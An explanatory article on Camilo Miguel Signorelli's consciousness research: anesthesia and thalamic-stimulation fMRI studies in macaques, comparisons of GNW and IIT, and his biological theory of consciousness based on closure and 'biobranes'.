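# Camilo Miguel Signorelli's neuroscience of consciousness: anesthesia, brain dynamics and biological theories

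## Signorelli's research and the science behind it

Camilo Miguel Signorelli is a consciousness researcher who works on brain imaging, mathematics and theoretical biology. In this field, consciousness means having any kind of experience, such as seeing a color, feeling pain or dreaming. Neuroscientists study how a brain that has experience differs from one that lacks it, and look for a theory that explains the difference. Signorelli and colleagues in Paris and Barcelona have measured how anesthesia changes activity across the cortex of macaques. Signorelli and Daniel Meling, a researcher in Zurich, have also argued that a science of consciousness must start from what makes cells and bodies alive.

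### Career and collaborators

Signorelli earned a doctorate in 2021 from Sorbonne University in Paris and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. The thesis, *Theoretical models and measures of conscious brain network dynamics*, already contains much of the later work. It sorts scientific models of consciousness by the kind of explanation they are meant to provide, uses tools inspired by two influential theories to compare awake and anesthetized brains, and ends with new concepts intended to avoid the reductionism of some existing models.

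Gustavo Deco and Béchir Jarraya directed the thesis. Deco is a computational neuroscientist at Pompeu Fabra, where research on the subject continues. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026), with Deco as last author, relates conscious states to how far brain activity departs from equilibrium. Jarraya and Lynn Uhrig work at NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging center in Gif-sur-Yvette, near Paris. Uhrig also belongs to the anesthesiology department of the Necker Hospital. The macaque research is based at NeuroSpin's Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit, UNICOG. UNICOG's *Selected publications of Camilo Miguel Signorelli* includes a 2021 analysis of anesthetized monkeys, written with Uhrig, Jarraya, Deco and Morten Kringelbach, and the 2020 paper with Meling, *Towards new concepts for a biological neuroscience of consciousness*.

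Signorelli's interest in biology predates both papers. *Consciousness interaction, from experiments to a multi-layer model*, which he presented at a 2019 conference in Oxford, describes a "prototype" theory with cellular principles among its basic ingredients.

Signorelli's mathematical work was based at Oxford's Department of Computer Science. In *Reasoning about conscious experience with axiomatic and graphical mathematics*, Signorelli, Wang and Coecke (2021) tried to formalize features of experience using process theories, a kind of mathematics that uses diagrams in place of equations. A wire represents a type of thing, and a box represents a process that turns input wires into output wires. Boxes combine one after another (f ∘ g) or side by side (f ⊗ g). Only the connections between parts matter, so a box can slide along its wire without changing the result.

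Signorelli and his two co-authors then read the wires and boxes as experiences. They define an experience as unified if its diagram cannot be redrawn as disconnected pieces. This gives a precise counterpart to the familiar fact that we experience sights and sounds together as one scene. They also use a toy example to recover the fact that one person's experience is private from another's. The definitions are exact, but they assume from the outset that such diagrams carry the structure of experience. The argument uses no brain data, so it can show what follows from this assumption but cannot test it.

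Signorelli's most recent affiliations point to Copenhagen. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025), an article on generative AI and the sense of self, lists Signorelli's affiliations as the University of Copenhagen's Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, followed by Oxford and a neurophysiology laboratory at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS) also lists Signorelli first on the organizing committee in its announcement of an October meeting in Copenhagen, *Models of Consciousness conference (MoC7) 2026* (2026).

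### Anesthesia as a research tool

To learn which brain activity matters for consciousness, researchers need to compare a conscious brain with an unconscious one while changing as little else as possible. Anesthesia comes close to allowing this, because researchers can scan the same animal awake and under a drug, control the dose, and let the effect wear off. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation modulates primate brain dynamics across states of consciousness*, Hoffner, Castro and colleagues (2025) add a medical reason for studying anesthesia. It resembles the disorders of consciousness that can follow brain injury, and it involves deep brain nuclei that also belong to the circuits for sleep and arousal.

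An anesthetic does many things besides removing consciousness, and a change on a brain scan may reflect any of them. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, including Signorelli and Jarraya, address this problem in two ways in *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* (2024). They compare propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine, which have distinct molecular mechanisms, and look for effects that the drugs share. They also require that a genuine correlate of consciousness return when consciousness returns, even while the anesthetic is still being given. They test this with recordings from anesthetized monkeys whose thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, was electrically stimulated.

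Because a monkey cannot describe its experience, the researchers rely on arousal to judge whether it is conscious. Their clinical score runs from 0 to 11 and draws on signs such as eye opening, reflexes and spontaneous movement. The stimulated animals scored 11 when awake and 0 under deep propofol. Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that an unresponsive animal is not necessarily unconscious, since it might be dreaming. When papers in this field report a "loss of consciousness" in macaques, the experimenters have inferred it from a loss of responsiveness.

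### What the scans measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind the activity of nearby neurons. It covers the whole brain but gives an indirect and rather slow record. In resting-state fMRI, the subject performs no cognitive task, and researchers study spontaneous brain activity.

From these recordings they compute functional connectivity, which is how strongly the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. The simplest method correlates two regions' signals over a whole scan. To track how connectivity changes from moment to moment, Hoffner and colleagues treated each region's signal as a wave and found its phase, or position in the cycle, at every time point. The cosine of the difference between two phases is 1 when the regions move in step and −1 when one peaks as the other reaches its lowest point.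 The 82 cortical regions form 3,321 pairs, each with its own cosine value at every time point. A clustering algorithm then grouped the sets of values from each time point into six recurring patterns.

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring between brain regions. For macaques, Hoffner and colleagues took it from CoCoMac, a database of anatomical connections. The wiring stays practically the same between an awake scan and an anesthetized one, so researchers can use it as a fixed reference for comparing functional patterns. These patterns resemble the anatomy more closely under anesthesia.

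Functional connectivity is a statistical relation and provides little information about causes. Activity in two brain regions may be correlated because one region drives the other or because a third drives both.

### Level, content and the hard problem

The macaque scans compare awake and anesthetized animals, so they bear only on the level of consciousness, meaning whether, or to what degree, a creature is conscious. Other experiments concern its contents. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye receives a different picture, and the viewer sees first one and then the other, although the pictures don't change. The viewer is awake throughout, so any change in the brain that matches the switch has to do with what the person sees.

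Philosophers also follow Ned Block in distinguishing phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, to be in a given state, while access consciousness is the availability of information for thought and report. Researchers disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness can occur without access, and about whether a theory that explains only access leaves anything out. The monkeys' arousal score measures neither directly, and open eyes and intact reflexes are weak evidence even of access.

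The hard problem of consciousness, a term David Chalmers introduced in 1995, is to explain why physical processing in the brain feels like anything. Chalmers argues that a full account of how the brain tells stimuli apart, remembers and reports would still leave that question open. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett reply that experience only seems non-physical, and that science need only explain why it seems that way to people.

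### Two leading theories

The global neuronal workspace theory (GNW), which Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed from earlier work by Bernard Baars, starts from the observation that much of the brain's processing is unconscious. Specialized circuits analyze shapes, sounds or words in parallel. According to GNW, a content becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections broadcast it across the brain, so that memory, planning and speech can all use it. In an event known as ignition, activity that would otherwise have died away in a sensory area suddenly spreads and sustains itself. On this theory, the visual system may still process a face that flashes by too quickly, but the face doesn't ignite the workspace, and the viewer reports seeing nothing.

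Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi originated, starts from experience. According to the theory, every experience is specific and forms a whole, so its physical basis must have both properties. IIT identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-and-effect structure. The amount of integration, written Φ (phi), measures how much the system as a whole specifies beyond what its parts specify.

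In a toy example, two switches, each on or off, copy each other's state at every step. The present state of the pair is enough to predict its next state exactly, which is worth two bits of information. But the present state of one switch alone gives no information about its own next state, so the whole has a surplus of two bits over its parts. If each switch copies itself instead, the pair is just as predictable, but each switch accounts for one bit alone and the surplus vanishes. The current theory uses a much more elaborate calculation, which is not feasible to do exactly for a real brain.

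GNW explains consciousness by what a system does with information, while IIT explains it by the physical organization of causes within the system. IIT's proponents expect the basis of consciousness to lie mainly toward the back of the cortex. GNW gives a large role to frontal and parietal regions, although its network is not anatomically fixed. In IIT, even inactive neurons can contribute to consciousness, because a neuron that could have fired but did not still constrains what happens next.

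### What counts as an explanation

Signorelli, Szczotka and Prentner (2021) argue in *Explanatory profiles of models of consciousness* that settling such disputes by experiment is harder than it looks, because the theories disagree on what an explanation of consciousness would be. They compare 14 models along three axes.

The mode of explanation is the theorist's goal. A mechanistic theorist wants to find the chain of causes in the nervous system that leads to an experience. A unificationist wants one coherent framework that explains facts that had seemed unrelated, as Newton's did for falling bodies and planets. The mechanism of explanation is the tool the theorist uses, which is either the function a system performs, which many different systems might share, or the particular causal structure that performs it. The target is either quantity, meaning what makes a system conscious rather than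 unconscious, or quality, meaning why an experience feels as it does.

| Axis | GNW | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (the goal) | Mechanistic | Unificationist |
| Mechanism (the tool) | Functional | Causal |
| Target | Quantity | Quality |

GNW and IIT thus fall on opposite sides of every axis. GNW researchers ask what makes a stimulus conscious, and it hardly matters whether the stimulus is a face or a tone. IIT's proponents also want to explain why seeing a face feels different from hearing a tone, but Signorelli and colleagues point out that, as of 2021, this work had not gone beyond the experience of space.

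This helps explain why results that look decisive often are not. The perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, grew out of IIT, but its results also fit GNW's ignition. GNW inspired an experiment on thalamic stimulation in monkeys, but the researchers noted that the outcome suited IIT as well. Signorelli and colleagues go further and argue that asking where in the brain consciousness resides makes sense only for a theory that is both mechanistic and causal, a combination they find in just two of the models. That seems too strong. A functional theory can allow that other systems might perform the function elsewhere and still predict which regions perform it in a macaque, and an experiment can prove that prediction wrong.

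The classification rests on modest evidence. The three authors collected quotations from each theory's proponents and independently scored each model from 1 to 3 for how strongly it leaned each way, or 0 if it fitted neither side. They call the result provisional and propose that a larger group of experts repeat the exercise. Some of the quotations could support more than one reading. IIT counts as unificationist partly because its proponents promise to account for "several seemingly disparate facts", which most scientists would promise of a good theory. The paper also concedes that proponents of functional theories often use causal language. The axes are more useful for deciding what to ask about a theory than for measuring it.

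Enactive and radically embodied approaches, which owe much to the biologist Francisco Varela, fit the second axis badly. They hold that consciousness arises together with the living body and that each constrains the other. Signorelli and colleagues class them as neither functional nor causal in the usual sense. These approaches are also the closest to the theory that Signorelli built with Meling, which looks for the basis of consciousness in how living systems maintain themselves.

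## Brain scans of anesthetized macaques

Distant regions of the cortex keep fluctuating together under general anesthesia. This puzzled researchers who thought such correlations in a resting brain reflected ongoing thought, because a deeply anesthetized animal is presumably not thinking. Barttfeld, Uhrig and colleagues (2015), in *Signature of consciousness in the dynamics of resting-state brain activity*, suspected that averaging over a whole scan hid the difference between the awake and anesthetized brain. They point out that an average may not describe any single moment, just as a fair coin lands heads half the time but no single toss is half heads.

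### Activity that follows the wiring

Barttfeld and colleagues scanned three macaques awake and under moderate and deep propofol sedation. They divided each 20-minute scan into short overlapping windows. Using 82 cortical regions and a clustering algorithm, as Hoffner and colleagues later did, they sorted the windows from all conditions into seven recurring patterns. They then ranked the patterns by how closely they resembled the structural connectivity, and pattern 7 was the closest match.

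In awake monkeys, a pattern's resemblance to the brain's wiring did not predict how often it occurred. Under sedation, it accounted for 93% of the variation in frequency among the seven patterns at the moderate dose and 87% at the deep dose. Patterns 1 and 2 vanished under sedation, while pattern 7 rose from 16% of the time in awake animals to 41% under moderate sedation and 48% under deep sedation.

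Pattern 1 has strong correlations even between distant regions, many of them negative, meaning that one region is active while the other is quiet. In pattern 7 the correlations are weak and fade quickly with distance. Barttfeld and colleagues connect the loss of negative correlations with GNW, which holds that one conscious content suppresses its competitors. But the monkeys had no task, so the scans don't identify any conscious content or show one suppressing another.

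They also considered whether anesthesia simply slows the brain down. If it did, a 20-minute scan should still catch all the patterns, only in a slower sequence. Allowing for delays of up to 4.8 seconds between regions also made almost no difference to the results.

Activity in an unconscious brain may follow the wiring so closely because the coupling between regions is weaker. López-González, Panda and colleagues (2021) suggest this explanation in *Loss of consciousness reduces the stability of brain hubs*, based on a computer model of the human brain. Each region in the model is an oscillator, and a single number, g, scales the strength of all the anatomical links between regions. When g is low, only regions with strong direct links affect each other much, so the correlations follow the wiring. When g is higher, activity travels further and regions without a direct link become correlated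 too. The value of g that best matched scans of 16 volunteers was 2.0 when they were awake, 0.9 under propofol and 1.4 during recovery. Brain-injured patients with reduced consciousness also had lower values than healthy people. Weaker coupling is therefore enough to produce the effect in a model, though anesthetics may produce it in some other way.

The evidence for this finding comes from more than three monkeys. Hoffner and colleagues list studies that found similar patterns in sedated people, in patients with impaired consciousness and during sleep.

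### Intrinsic ignition and the cortical hierarchy

Signorelli, Uhrig, Kringelbach, Jarraya and Deco then asked how such changes could lead to a loss of consciousness. In their 2021 *NeuroImage* paper, they suggest that conscious access depends on the cortical hierarchy, in which some regions integrate or drive activity more than others. They studied this hierarchy in awake and anesthetized macaques using intrinsic ignition, a measure of how widely a spontaneous burst of activity in one region is followed by coordinated activity elsewhere.

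Deco and Kringelbach (2017), in *Hierarchy of Information Processing in the Brain*, had proposed the framework. Deco, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2017), in *Novel Intrinsic Ignition Method Measuring Local-Global Integration Characterizes Wakefulness and Deep Sleep*, give the calculation:

1. Put each region's signal on a standard scale, and mark an event whenever the signal rises through a fixed threshold.
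2. After each event, examine the whole brain for a short time. They used four successive scans, or about eight seconds.
3. At each moment, compare the phases φ of every pair of regions j and k, using P = exp(−3|φⱼ − φₖ|). P is 1 when the two are in step, about 0.22 when they are half a radian apart, and close to 0 when they are opposite.
4. Choose a cutoff, link every pair whose P exceeds it, and count the regions in the largest connected group. Repeat this for cutoffs from 0 to 1 and combine the counts into one value for integration.
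5. Average that value over all of a region's events to get the region's intrinsic ignition.

Suppose there are five brain regions and, at some cutoff, A is linked to B, B to C, and D to E. The largest connected group is then A, B and C, three of the five regions, even though A and C have no direct link.

The standard deviation of intrinsic ignition across regions measures hierarchy. If all regions have the same value, there is no hierarchy. Deco and colleagues tested the method on 18 people who fell into deep sleep in a scanner. Intrinsic ignition was higher during wakefulness in all 90 regions they examined, and it varied more across regions.

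This differs from ignition in GNW, which follows a stimulus. Under GNW, one would also expect a sharp drop in scores between the workspace and the rest of the brain, but Deco and colleagues found a gradual decline when they ranked the regions. They still consider the result compatible with GNW because some regions scored well above others.

The calculation shows only that coordination followed an event in one region, not that the region caused it, though the name "ignition" suggests it did. The largest connected group doesn't even have to include that region.

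According to the abstract, intrinsic ignition revealed hierarchical differences in space and time within the macaque cortex, and these changed strongly with the depth of anesthesia and the drug. Higher ignition values went with rich, flexible activity, and lower values with rigid activity driven by the brain's wiring. Anesthesia disrupted the spatial and temporal hierarchies in different ways, involving different networks. Signorelli and his coauthors conclude that a disrupted hierarchy is a new signature of consciousness loss, meaning a measurable feature of brain activity that differs between conscious and unconscious states.

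The abstract gives no effect sizes. Comparing awake and anesthetized animals can support its claim about a signature, but its claim about conscious access is still a hypothesis, because resting animals receive no stimulus that they could consciously access. The changes differed between drugs, so some may also be side effects. However, *Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome* (2023) reports a weaker ignition hierarchy in brain-injured patients with disorders of consciousness, so this effect is not unique to anesthetics.

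### Three drugs and three measures

In 2024, Luppi and colleagues, including Signorelli, analyzed the same macaque scans again. Signorelli visually checked all 157 scans, taken from five monkeys, for movement or faulty recording, and 119 remained. These covered wakefulness, ketamine, and light and deep levels of both propofol and sevoflurane, with three monkeys in each condition except deep sevoflurane, which had two. The three propofol monkeys were the same ones Barttfeld and colleagues had studied. When these papers agree, different calculations have led to similar conclusions about overlapping data, which is weaker support than the same result in new animals.

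Gradient range is calculated by placing the 82 regions along a line, so that regions with similar patterns of functional connections to the rest of the cortex are close together. The range is the distance between the two ends. Luppi and colleagues interpret a large range as a deep processing hierarchy. With the standard settings, the range shrank significantly under ketamine and deep propofol but not under sevoflurane or light propofol. When similarity was calculated differently, the range shrank under every drug and dose.

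Hierarchical integration is calculated by breaking functional connectivity down into a series of patterns. In the first, activity rises and falls together across the whole cortex, while later patterns divide the cortex into smaller and smaller opposing groups. Each pattern has a weight, or eigenvalue. The formula corrects for the number and size of the groups, but the first pattern has only one group, so the corrections drop out and leave Λ₁²/N², where Λ₁ is the first pattern's weight and N is the number of regions. If activity in all 82 regions rose and fell in perfect unison, Λ₁ would be 82 and the measure would equal 1. If the regions were all independent, it would be about 0.00015.

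Every drug at every dose lowered hierarchical integration, the most consistent of the three measures. Despite its name, it measures how coordinated activity is across the whole cortex, not which regions lead. The companion measure, hierarchical segregation, which measures the division into smaller groups, gave inconsistent results. This result therefore supports a loss of integration better than it supports the 2021 claim about hierarchy.

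Harmonic energy relates brain activity to structural connectivity, the brain's wiring diagram. The diagram has 82 patterns, somewhat like the notes a string can produce. They range from coarse ones that divide the brain into left and right to fine ones in which even strongly connected neighbors differ. Brain activity at each moment is a sum of these patterns in different amounts. The energy of pattern k is |ωₖ|²λₖ², where ωₖ is the amount present and λₖ is larger for finer patterns. Total energy rose under deep anesthesia with all three drugs, but not under light anesthesia.

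Luppi and colleagues take the rise to mean that the wiring constrains activity more tightly. This isn't obvious from the formula, which gives the most weight to fine patterns, the ones least tied to the wiring. They argue that a map of 82 regions has no really fine patterns. Human studies use about 18,000 patterns, and by that standard all 82 are coarse. The argument is reasonable, but testing it would require a more detailed macaque map.

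### Waking animals while the drug continues

In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (2022), Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues woke monkeys without stopping the propofol, to separate unconsciousness from the drug's other effects. They implanted an electrode in the thalamus of two macaques and stimulated either the central thalamus or a control site in the ventrolateral thalamus, at 3 or 5 volts.

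Central stimulation at 3 volts raised the arousal score from 0 to 3 out of 11, about the level of light anesthesia. At 5 volts, the score rose to 9, and the monkeys opened their eyes and moved their limbs. When the control site was stimulated, it stayed at 0.

The researchers also played sequences of tones. A single odd tone can produce a response in an unconscious brain, but noticing that a whole sequence breaks a rule is thought to require conscious access. Central stimulation at 5 volts partly restored the response to unusual sequences, including activity in prefrontal and parietal cortex. The evidence therefore includes more than open eyes and reflexes, but Tasserie and colleagues did not run the tone test during control stimulation.

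Luppi and colleagues applied their three measures to the resting scans from this experiment:

| | Propofol alone | Central, 3 V | Central, 5 V | Control, 3 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal (0–11) | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Gradient range | Reduced | Back to waking level | Inconclusive | No effect |
| Hierarchical integration | Reduced | Partly restored | Back to waking level | Slightly restored |
| Harmonic energy | Raised | Partly reversed | Back to waking level | Partly reversed |

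Hierarchical integration and harmonic energy follow arousal fairly well when the stimulation is central. Gradient range does not follow arousal. It recovered at 3 volts, when the animals had barely roused, but gave no clear result at 5 volts, when they were awake.

The results at the control site are a bigger problem. In their abstract, Luppi and colleagues write that stimulating it had no such effects, yet they report significant shifts in two of the three measures at 3 volts, in an animal that did not stir. They suggest that integration may have to pass some minimum before behavior changes. If so, a partial recovery of these measures is not evidence that an animal is waking up. Oddly, they report no such shifts at the control site at 5 volts. If the current had spread to the central thalamus, a higher voltage should have produced a larger effect. All the control scans came from one monkey,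 so chance or some peculiarity of that animal may explain the results.

Tasserie and colleagues found, using the seven-pattern method, that 5-volt control stimulation made activity resemble the brain's wiring more, as if anesthesia had deepened. Stimulating the control site therefore had an effect, even though it never woke the animals.

Luppi and colleagues also combined both sets of scans and found that the three measures together explained 44% of the variance in arousal. Hierarchical integration contributed 56% of that (about a quarter of the total variance), harmonic energy 30% and gradient range 14%. The researchers had assessed arousal outside the scanner and gave every scan in a condition the same score, so the analysis can separate conditions but can't show whether the measures track an animal's arousal from one scan to the next.

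Other features of the experiment limit what it can prove. The awake scans came from three other monkeys, so individual differences may have affected the comparison with wakefulness, though not the comparison between stimulation on and off. Central stimulation at 5 volts also raised heart rate and blood pressure, which could have affected the fMRI signal because it depends on blood oxygen. But EEG, which records electrical activity directly, also showed weaker slow delta waves and a less regular signal, so a purely vascular explanation is unlikely.

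A separate group at MIT, Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021), also reported in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* that stimulating the thalamus reversed the effects of propofol in macaques. They recorded from electrodes inside the cortex and thalamus. Their result supports the role of the thalamus, but not the three fMRI measures, which need coverage of the whole cortex.

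Recent work has focused more on explaining the effect than on repeating it in more animals. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026), researchers built a model from macaque wiring in which the central and control sites differed only in their connections to the cortex. Stimulating the central site still restored integration better, so these connections may account for much of its effect. Pérez-Ordoyo, Tasserie and colleagues, whose team includes Luppi, Deco and Jarraya, also model the experiment in *Restoring signatures of consciousness by thalamic stimulation in a whole-brain model* (2025). In *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* (2026), researchers scanned 16 volunteers under propofol and found the largest change in functional connectivity in the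 pulvinar, a different part of the thalamus. This is compatible with the macaque result, because the part that changes most need not be the part that can wake an animal.

### What unresponsiveness leaves open

Anesthesia shows how risky it is to judge consciousness by behavior. Luppi and colleagues cite a study of volunteers who received increasing doses of propofol. The volunteers' brains still responded to painful stimuli after they had stopped reacting outwardly, and the brain responses disappeared only at a higher dose. Between those two doses, a person might be cut off from the outside world and still have experiences.

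The problem is clearer with ketamine, because people anesthetized with it report vivid hallucinations and dreamlike experiences. In the macaques, ketamine changed all three measures in the same direction as deep propofol. If the monkeys were having such experiences, they were still conscious when the measures changed. The agreement between drugs would then be evidence that the measures track disconnection from the environment, which all three drugs cause. Luppi and colleagues accept this and adopt "sensory disconnection" as the more conservative interpretation of their results, although the paper's title refers to the loss and restoration of consciousness.

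*Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (2020) reports that when researchers stimulated the prefrontal and parietal cortex with a drug that mimics the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, the level of consciousness, again judged from behavior, did not track EEG measures of connectivity. The paper concludes that reduced connectivity might reflect a loss of higher cognition, or might be a mere by-product of anesthesia. EEG and fMRI measure different things, so this result does not refute the macaque findings, but it counts against treating any one connectivity measure as a test for consciousness.

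A better test would compare subjects who behave alike but differ in whether they are conscious. Luppi, Vohryzek and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness*, came close to this with 22 brain-injured patients. Earlier fMRI tests had found signs of hidden consciousness in eight of them and none in the other 14, though their behavior did not reveal this difference. The human version of harmonic energy distinguished the two groups. It shifted in the opposite direction in volunteers who stayed awake but had altered experiences after taking LSD or a low dose of ketamine.

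This is the strongest evidence that the harmonic measure detects more than outward responsiveness. Most tests for hidden consciousness, however, require a patient to perform a mental task, such as imagining playing tennis. A patient who was dreaming, or who could not understand the instruction, would fail and be counted as unconscious.

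## The theory that consciousness depends on living organization

Signorelli and Meling object that the leading theories of consciousness leave out what makes a neuron alive. GNW and IIT treat neurons as units that broadcast signals or take part in patterns of cause and effect. Either description would fit any parts that interacted in the same way. Signorelli and Meling prefer to picture neurons as small organisms that interact to get the energy and materials they need to survive.

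They call both theories computational, which fits GNW better than IIT, since Signorelli's own classification of theories treats IIT as causal rather than functional. The objection doesn't depend on that label, but a defender of either theory could reply that metabolism may keep neurons working without explaining consciousness, just as fuel keeps an engine running without explaining what the engine does. The disagreement is about whether life is part of consciousness or only something a working brain needs.

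### The living body and the lived body

Signorelli and Meling trace the hard problem to the assumption that mind and matter are two substances, each with fixed properties. They propose thinking in terms of processes instead. Following the philosopher Evan Thompson, they distinguish two modes of a single body: the living body, which is the organism as a biologist studies it, and the lived body, which is the same organism as it experiences itself. When someone presses a hand against a table, a physiologist can record the nerves firing, while the person feels the pressure.

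On this view the two modes arise together. Bodily processes shape experience and are constrained by it, and neither reduces to the other. Signorelli and Meling conclude that consciousness requires a living body and that no account of brain states alone can explain it.

This restates the hard problem without solving it. Signorelli and Meling accept that the question is now why a living body is also experienced from the inside, which still needs an answer. The theory also assumes that consciousness requires a living body. Thomas Nagel asked how a physical process could feel like anything, and Thompson's version replaces "physical" with "bodily". This change limits the question to bodies, but gives no independent reason to think that only living bodies have experiences.

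### Closure, from the cell to the nervous system

What makes a body alive, according to Signorelli and Meling, is closure, the property of a network of processes that depend on and regenerate one another. Their example begins with glucose entering a cell. An enzyme, glucokinase, transfers a phosphate group to it from ATP, the molecule that carries the cell's energy:

Glucose + ATP → glucose-6-phosphate + ADP

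The enzyme comes from the same metabolism it helps run. A cell has metabolic closure when its network of reactions produces all the catalysts it needs.

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, to define life. It adds a semipermeable boundary around a network of reactions, and the boundary and the network maintain each other. For example, a cell's membrane holds the reacting molecules together, and their reactions produce the membrane. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) contrasts a bacterium, which can produce another bacterium by dividing, with a virus, which needs a host cell to reproduce.

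A closed system in this sense can still exchange material with its surroundings. The cell takes in food and expels waste, but its own organization regulates the exchange.

Operational closure extends the idea to systems without a physical membrane. These systems regenerate their pattern of organization, but not necessarily their components. Signorelli and Meling's examples include the immune system, the nervous system and an insect colony. In the nervous system, perception guides movement, which changes what the animal perceives next. Biological autonomy is closure that extends from a living system's metabolism to its actions in its environment. For instance, a bacterium that swims toward sugar feeds the metabolism that powers its swimming.

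Closure becomes harder to establish as systems get larger. Biochemists can trace the reactions that build a membrane, but it is much less clear which interactions regenerate the organization of a nervous system, or where such a system ends. The theory depends on this looser kind of closure to extend its account from cells to consciousness.

### Biobranes and autobranes

A biobrane is a self-sustaining biological system within an organism, bounded by a physical membrane or only by its organization. The name comes from "brane", a physics term for a membrane-like object that can have many dimensions. Signorelli and Meling intended only a mathematical analogy and left the mathematics for later work.

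An autobrane is a biobrane whose component units, such as cells, are themselves closed and self-regulating. A layer of neurons and their supporting glial cells might qualify. Signorelli and Meling give the immune system as an example of a biobrane. Since it consists largely of cells, it would seem to be an autobrane too by their definition. They also suggest that molecular gradients might act as biobranes, but it isn't obvious that a gradient sustains itself.

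Biobranes combine according to a principle called compositionality, under which the parts and the whole define each other. What counts as a part depends on the property of the whole that a researcher wants to explain. For oscillations across the whole brain, the relevant parts are groups of oscillating cells, which need not match anatomical regions. Biobranes form a composition only if the system they make together is also closed and self-regulating. This resembles a rule in the process theories that Signorelli used at Oxford, where joining two processes gives another process.

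Signorelli and Meling conjecture that consciousness arises together with compositions of this kind. In an unconscious animal, each biobrane operates mostly independently. In a conscious one, they disrupt each other's activity and form a larger system. For example, a molecular biobrane might supply neurotransmitters to a neural one, and the resulting neural activity would change the chemical concentrations. The types of biobranes involved, and how strongly they interact, correspond to the content of experience. A richer experience should therefore involve more biobranes, and losing one should remove the corresponding awareness.

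Dreamless sleep is a problem for the conjecture. A sleeping animal still regulates its temperature, breathing and blood chemistry as one organism, so closure of the whole doesn't distinguish it from a waking animal. Signorelli and Meling add that experience becomes conscious when the system's activity returns to it as a meaningful benefit. But digestion also benefits the whole animal, awake or asleep. The theory can't yet be used to identify which living systems are conscious at a given moment, because it doesn't provide a way to tell the right kind of composition from ordinary bodily regulation.

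### Another reading of the disrupted hierarchy

The theory has its own explanation for why the cortical hierarchy breaks down under anesthesia. Some regions belong to more overlapping biobranes than others, so they look like the top of a hierarchy. When the biobranes separate, the overlaps disappear and the hierarchy seems to collapse, although each biobrane has only returned to its own rhythm. Different drugs might separate different biobranes, which would fit the drug-specific changes in the macaques.

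GNW's proponents could explain the same scans by saying that a workspace that actually broadcasts to the rest of the brain had failed. The scans can't show which account is right, because the analyses covered only the cortex and included no signals from the heart, lungs or metabolism.

They also show a problem with the biological account. Signorelli and Meling predict that as awareness rises, connectivity falls within each autobrane and increases between autobranes. Luppi and colleagues found that every drug lowered coordination across the whole cortex. This contradicts the prediction if the cortex is one autobrane but fits it if the cortex contains several, so the same data can count for or against the theory until someone specifies the autobranes.

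### A measure of autonomy

Signorelli and Meling propose a measure that could make the theory more exact. They adapted it from Fernández and colleagues, who define emergence, E, as the amount of information a process produces, on a scale from 0 to 1, and self-organization, S, as 1 − E. Complexity, C, is the product E × S, so it is zero for both a completely uniform signal and a completely random one. If a signal is off three-quarters of the time and on for the rest, E is about 0.81, S about 0.19 and C about 0.15. Fernández and colleagues multiply the product by 4 so that C runs from 0 to 1. Signorelli and Meling omit the 4, so their C cannot exceed 0.25, but the factor would cancel in the ratios that follow.

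The autonomy of one biobrane, or layer, is A_l = C_l/C_w, its complexity divided by that of the whole system. The autonomy of the whole is A_w = C_w/C_E, where C_E is the complexity of the environment. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that a system produces more of its own complexity than its surroundings do. Consciousness should go with low A_l and high A_w. These invented numbers show how the measure works:

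| | Awake | Anesthetized |
|---|---|---|
| Layer complexity, C_l | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Whole-system complexity, C_w | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Environmental complexity, C_E | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Layer autonomy, A_l | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Whole-system autonomy, A_w | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Much of this apparent support for the theory follows from its definitions. C_w is the denominator of A_l and the numerator of A_w, so if C_l and C_E stay the same, a rise in C_w must lower A_l and raise A_w. Signorelli and Meling present the higher complexity of the awake brain as a consequence of reduced layer autonomy, but they need C_w to calculate that autonomy.

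Measured values could still prove the prediction wrong, because anesthesia may also change the layers. If C_l fell to 0.05 in the example, A_l would be 0.5 under anesthesia, lower than in the awake animal. The meaning of C_w also needs to be settled before anyone takes the measurements, because Signorelli and Meling describe it as the complexity of the other biobranes when they define A_l, but as the complexity of the whole system when they define A_w.

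The ratio has no term for interaction, so it cannot show that layers have become coupled. C_w could rise because the activity of one organ alone grew more complex. The measure also does not detect life. Fernández and colleagues tried it on random Boolean networks, computer models in which each node switches on or off according to fixed rules chosen at random. When a 96-node network served as the environment for a 32-node one, the smaller network's autonomy ranged from about 0.39 to 3.41, depending on how densely each network was connected. They also point out that S is the same whether a system produces its order itself or has it imposed from outside, a distinction that biological autonomy depends on. Signorelli and Meling accept that complexity alone is not enough for consciousness. At best, then, the measure could compare states of an organism that researchers already know to be alive.

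### A multilayer network of brain and body

*From brain-body function to conscious interactions* (Signorelli, Díaz Boils and colleagues, 2022) recasts the idea as a multilayer network. The network groups connections into layers by type, such as neural, metabolic or cardiac, and each type has its own color. Connections can run within a layer or between layers. When two layers interact, they merge into one network that keeps both colors.

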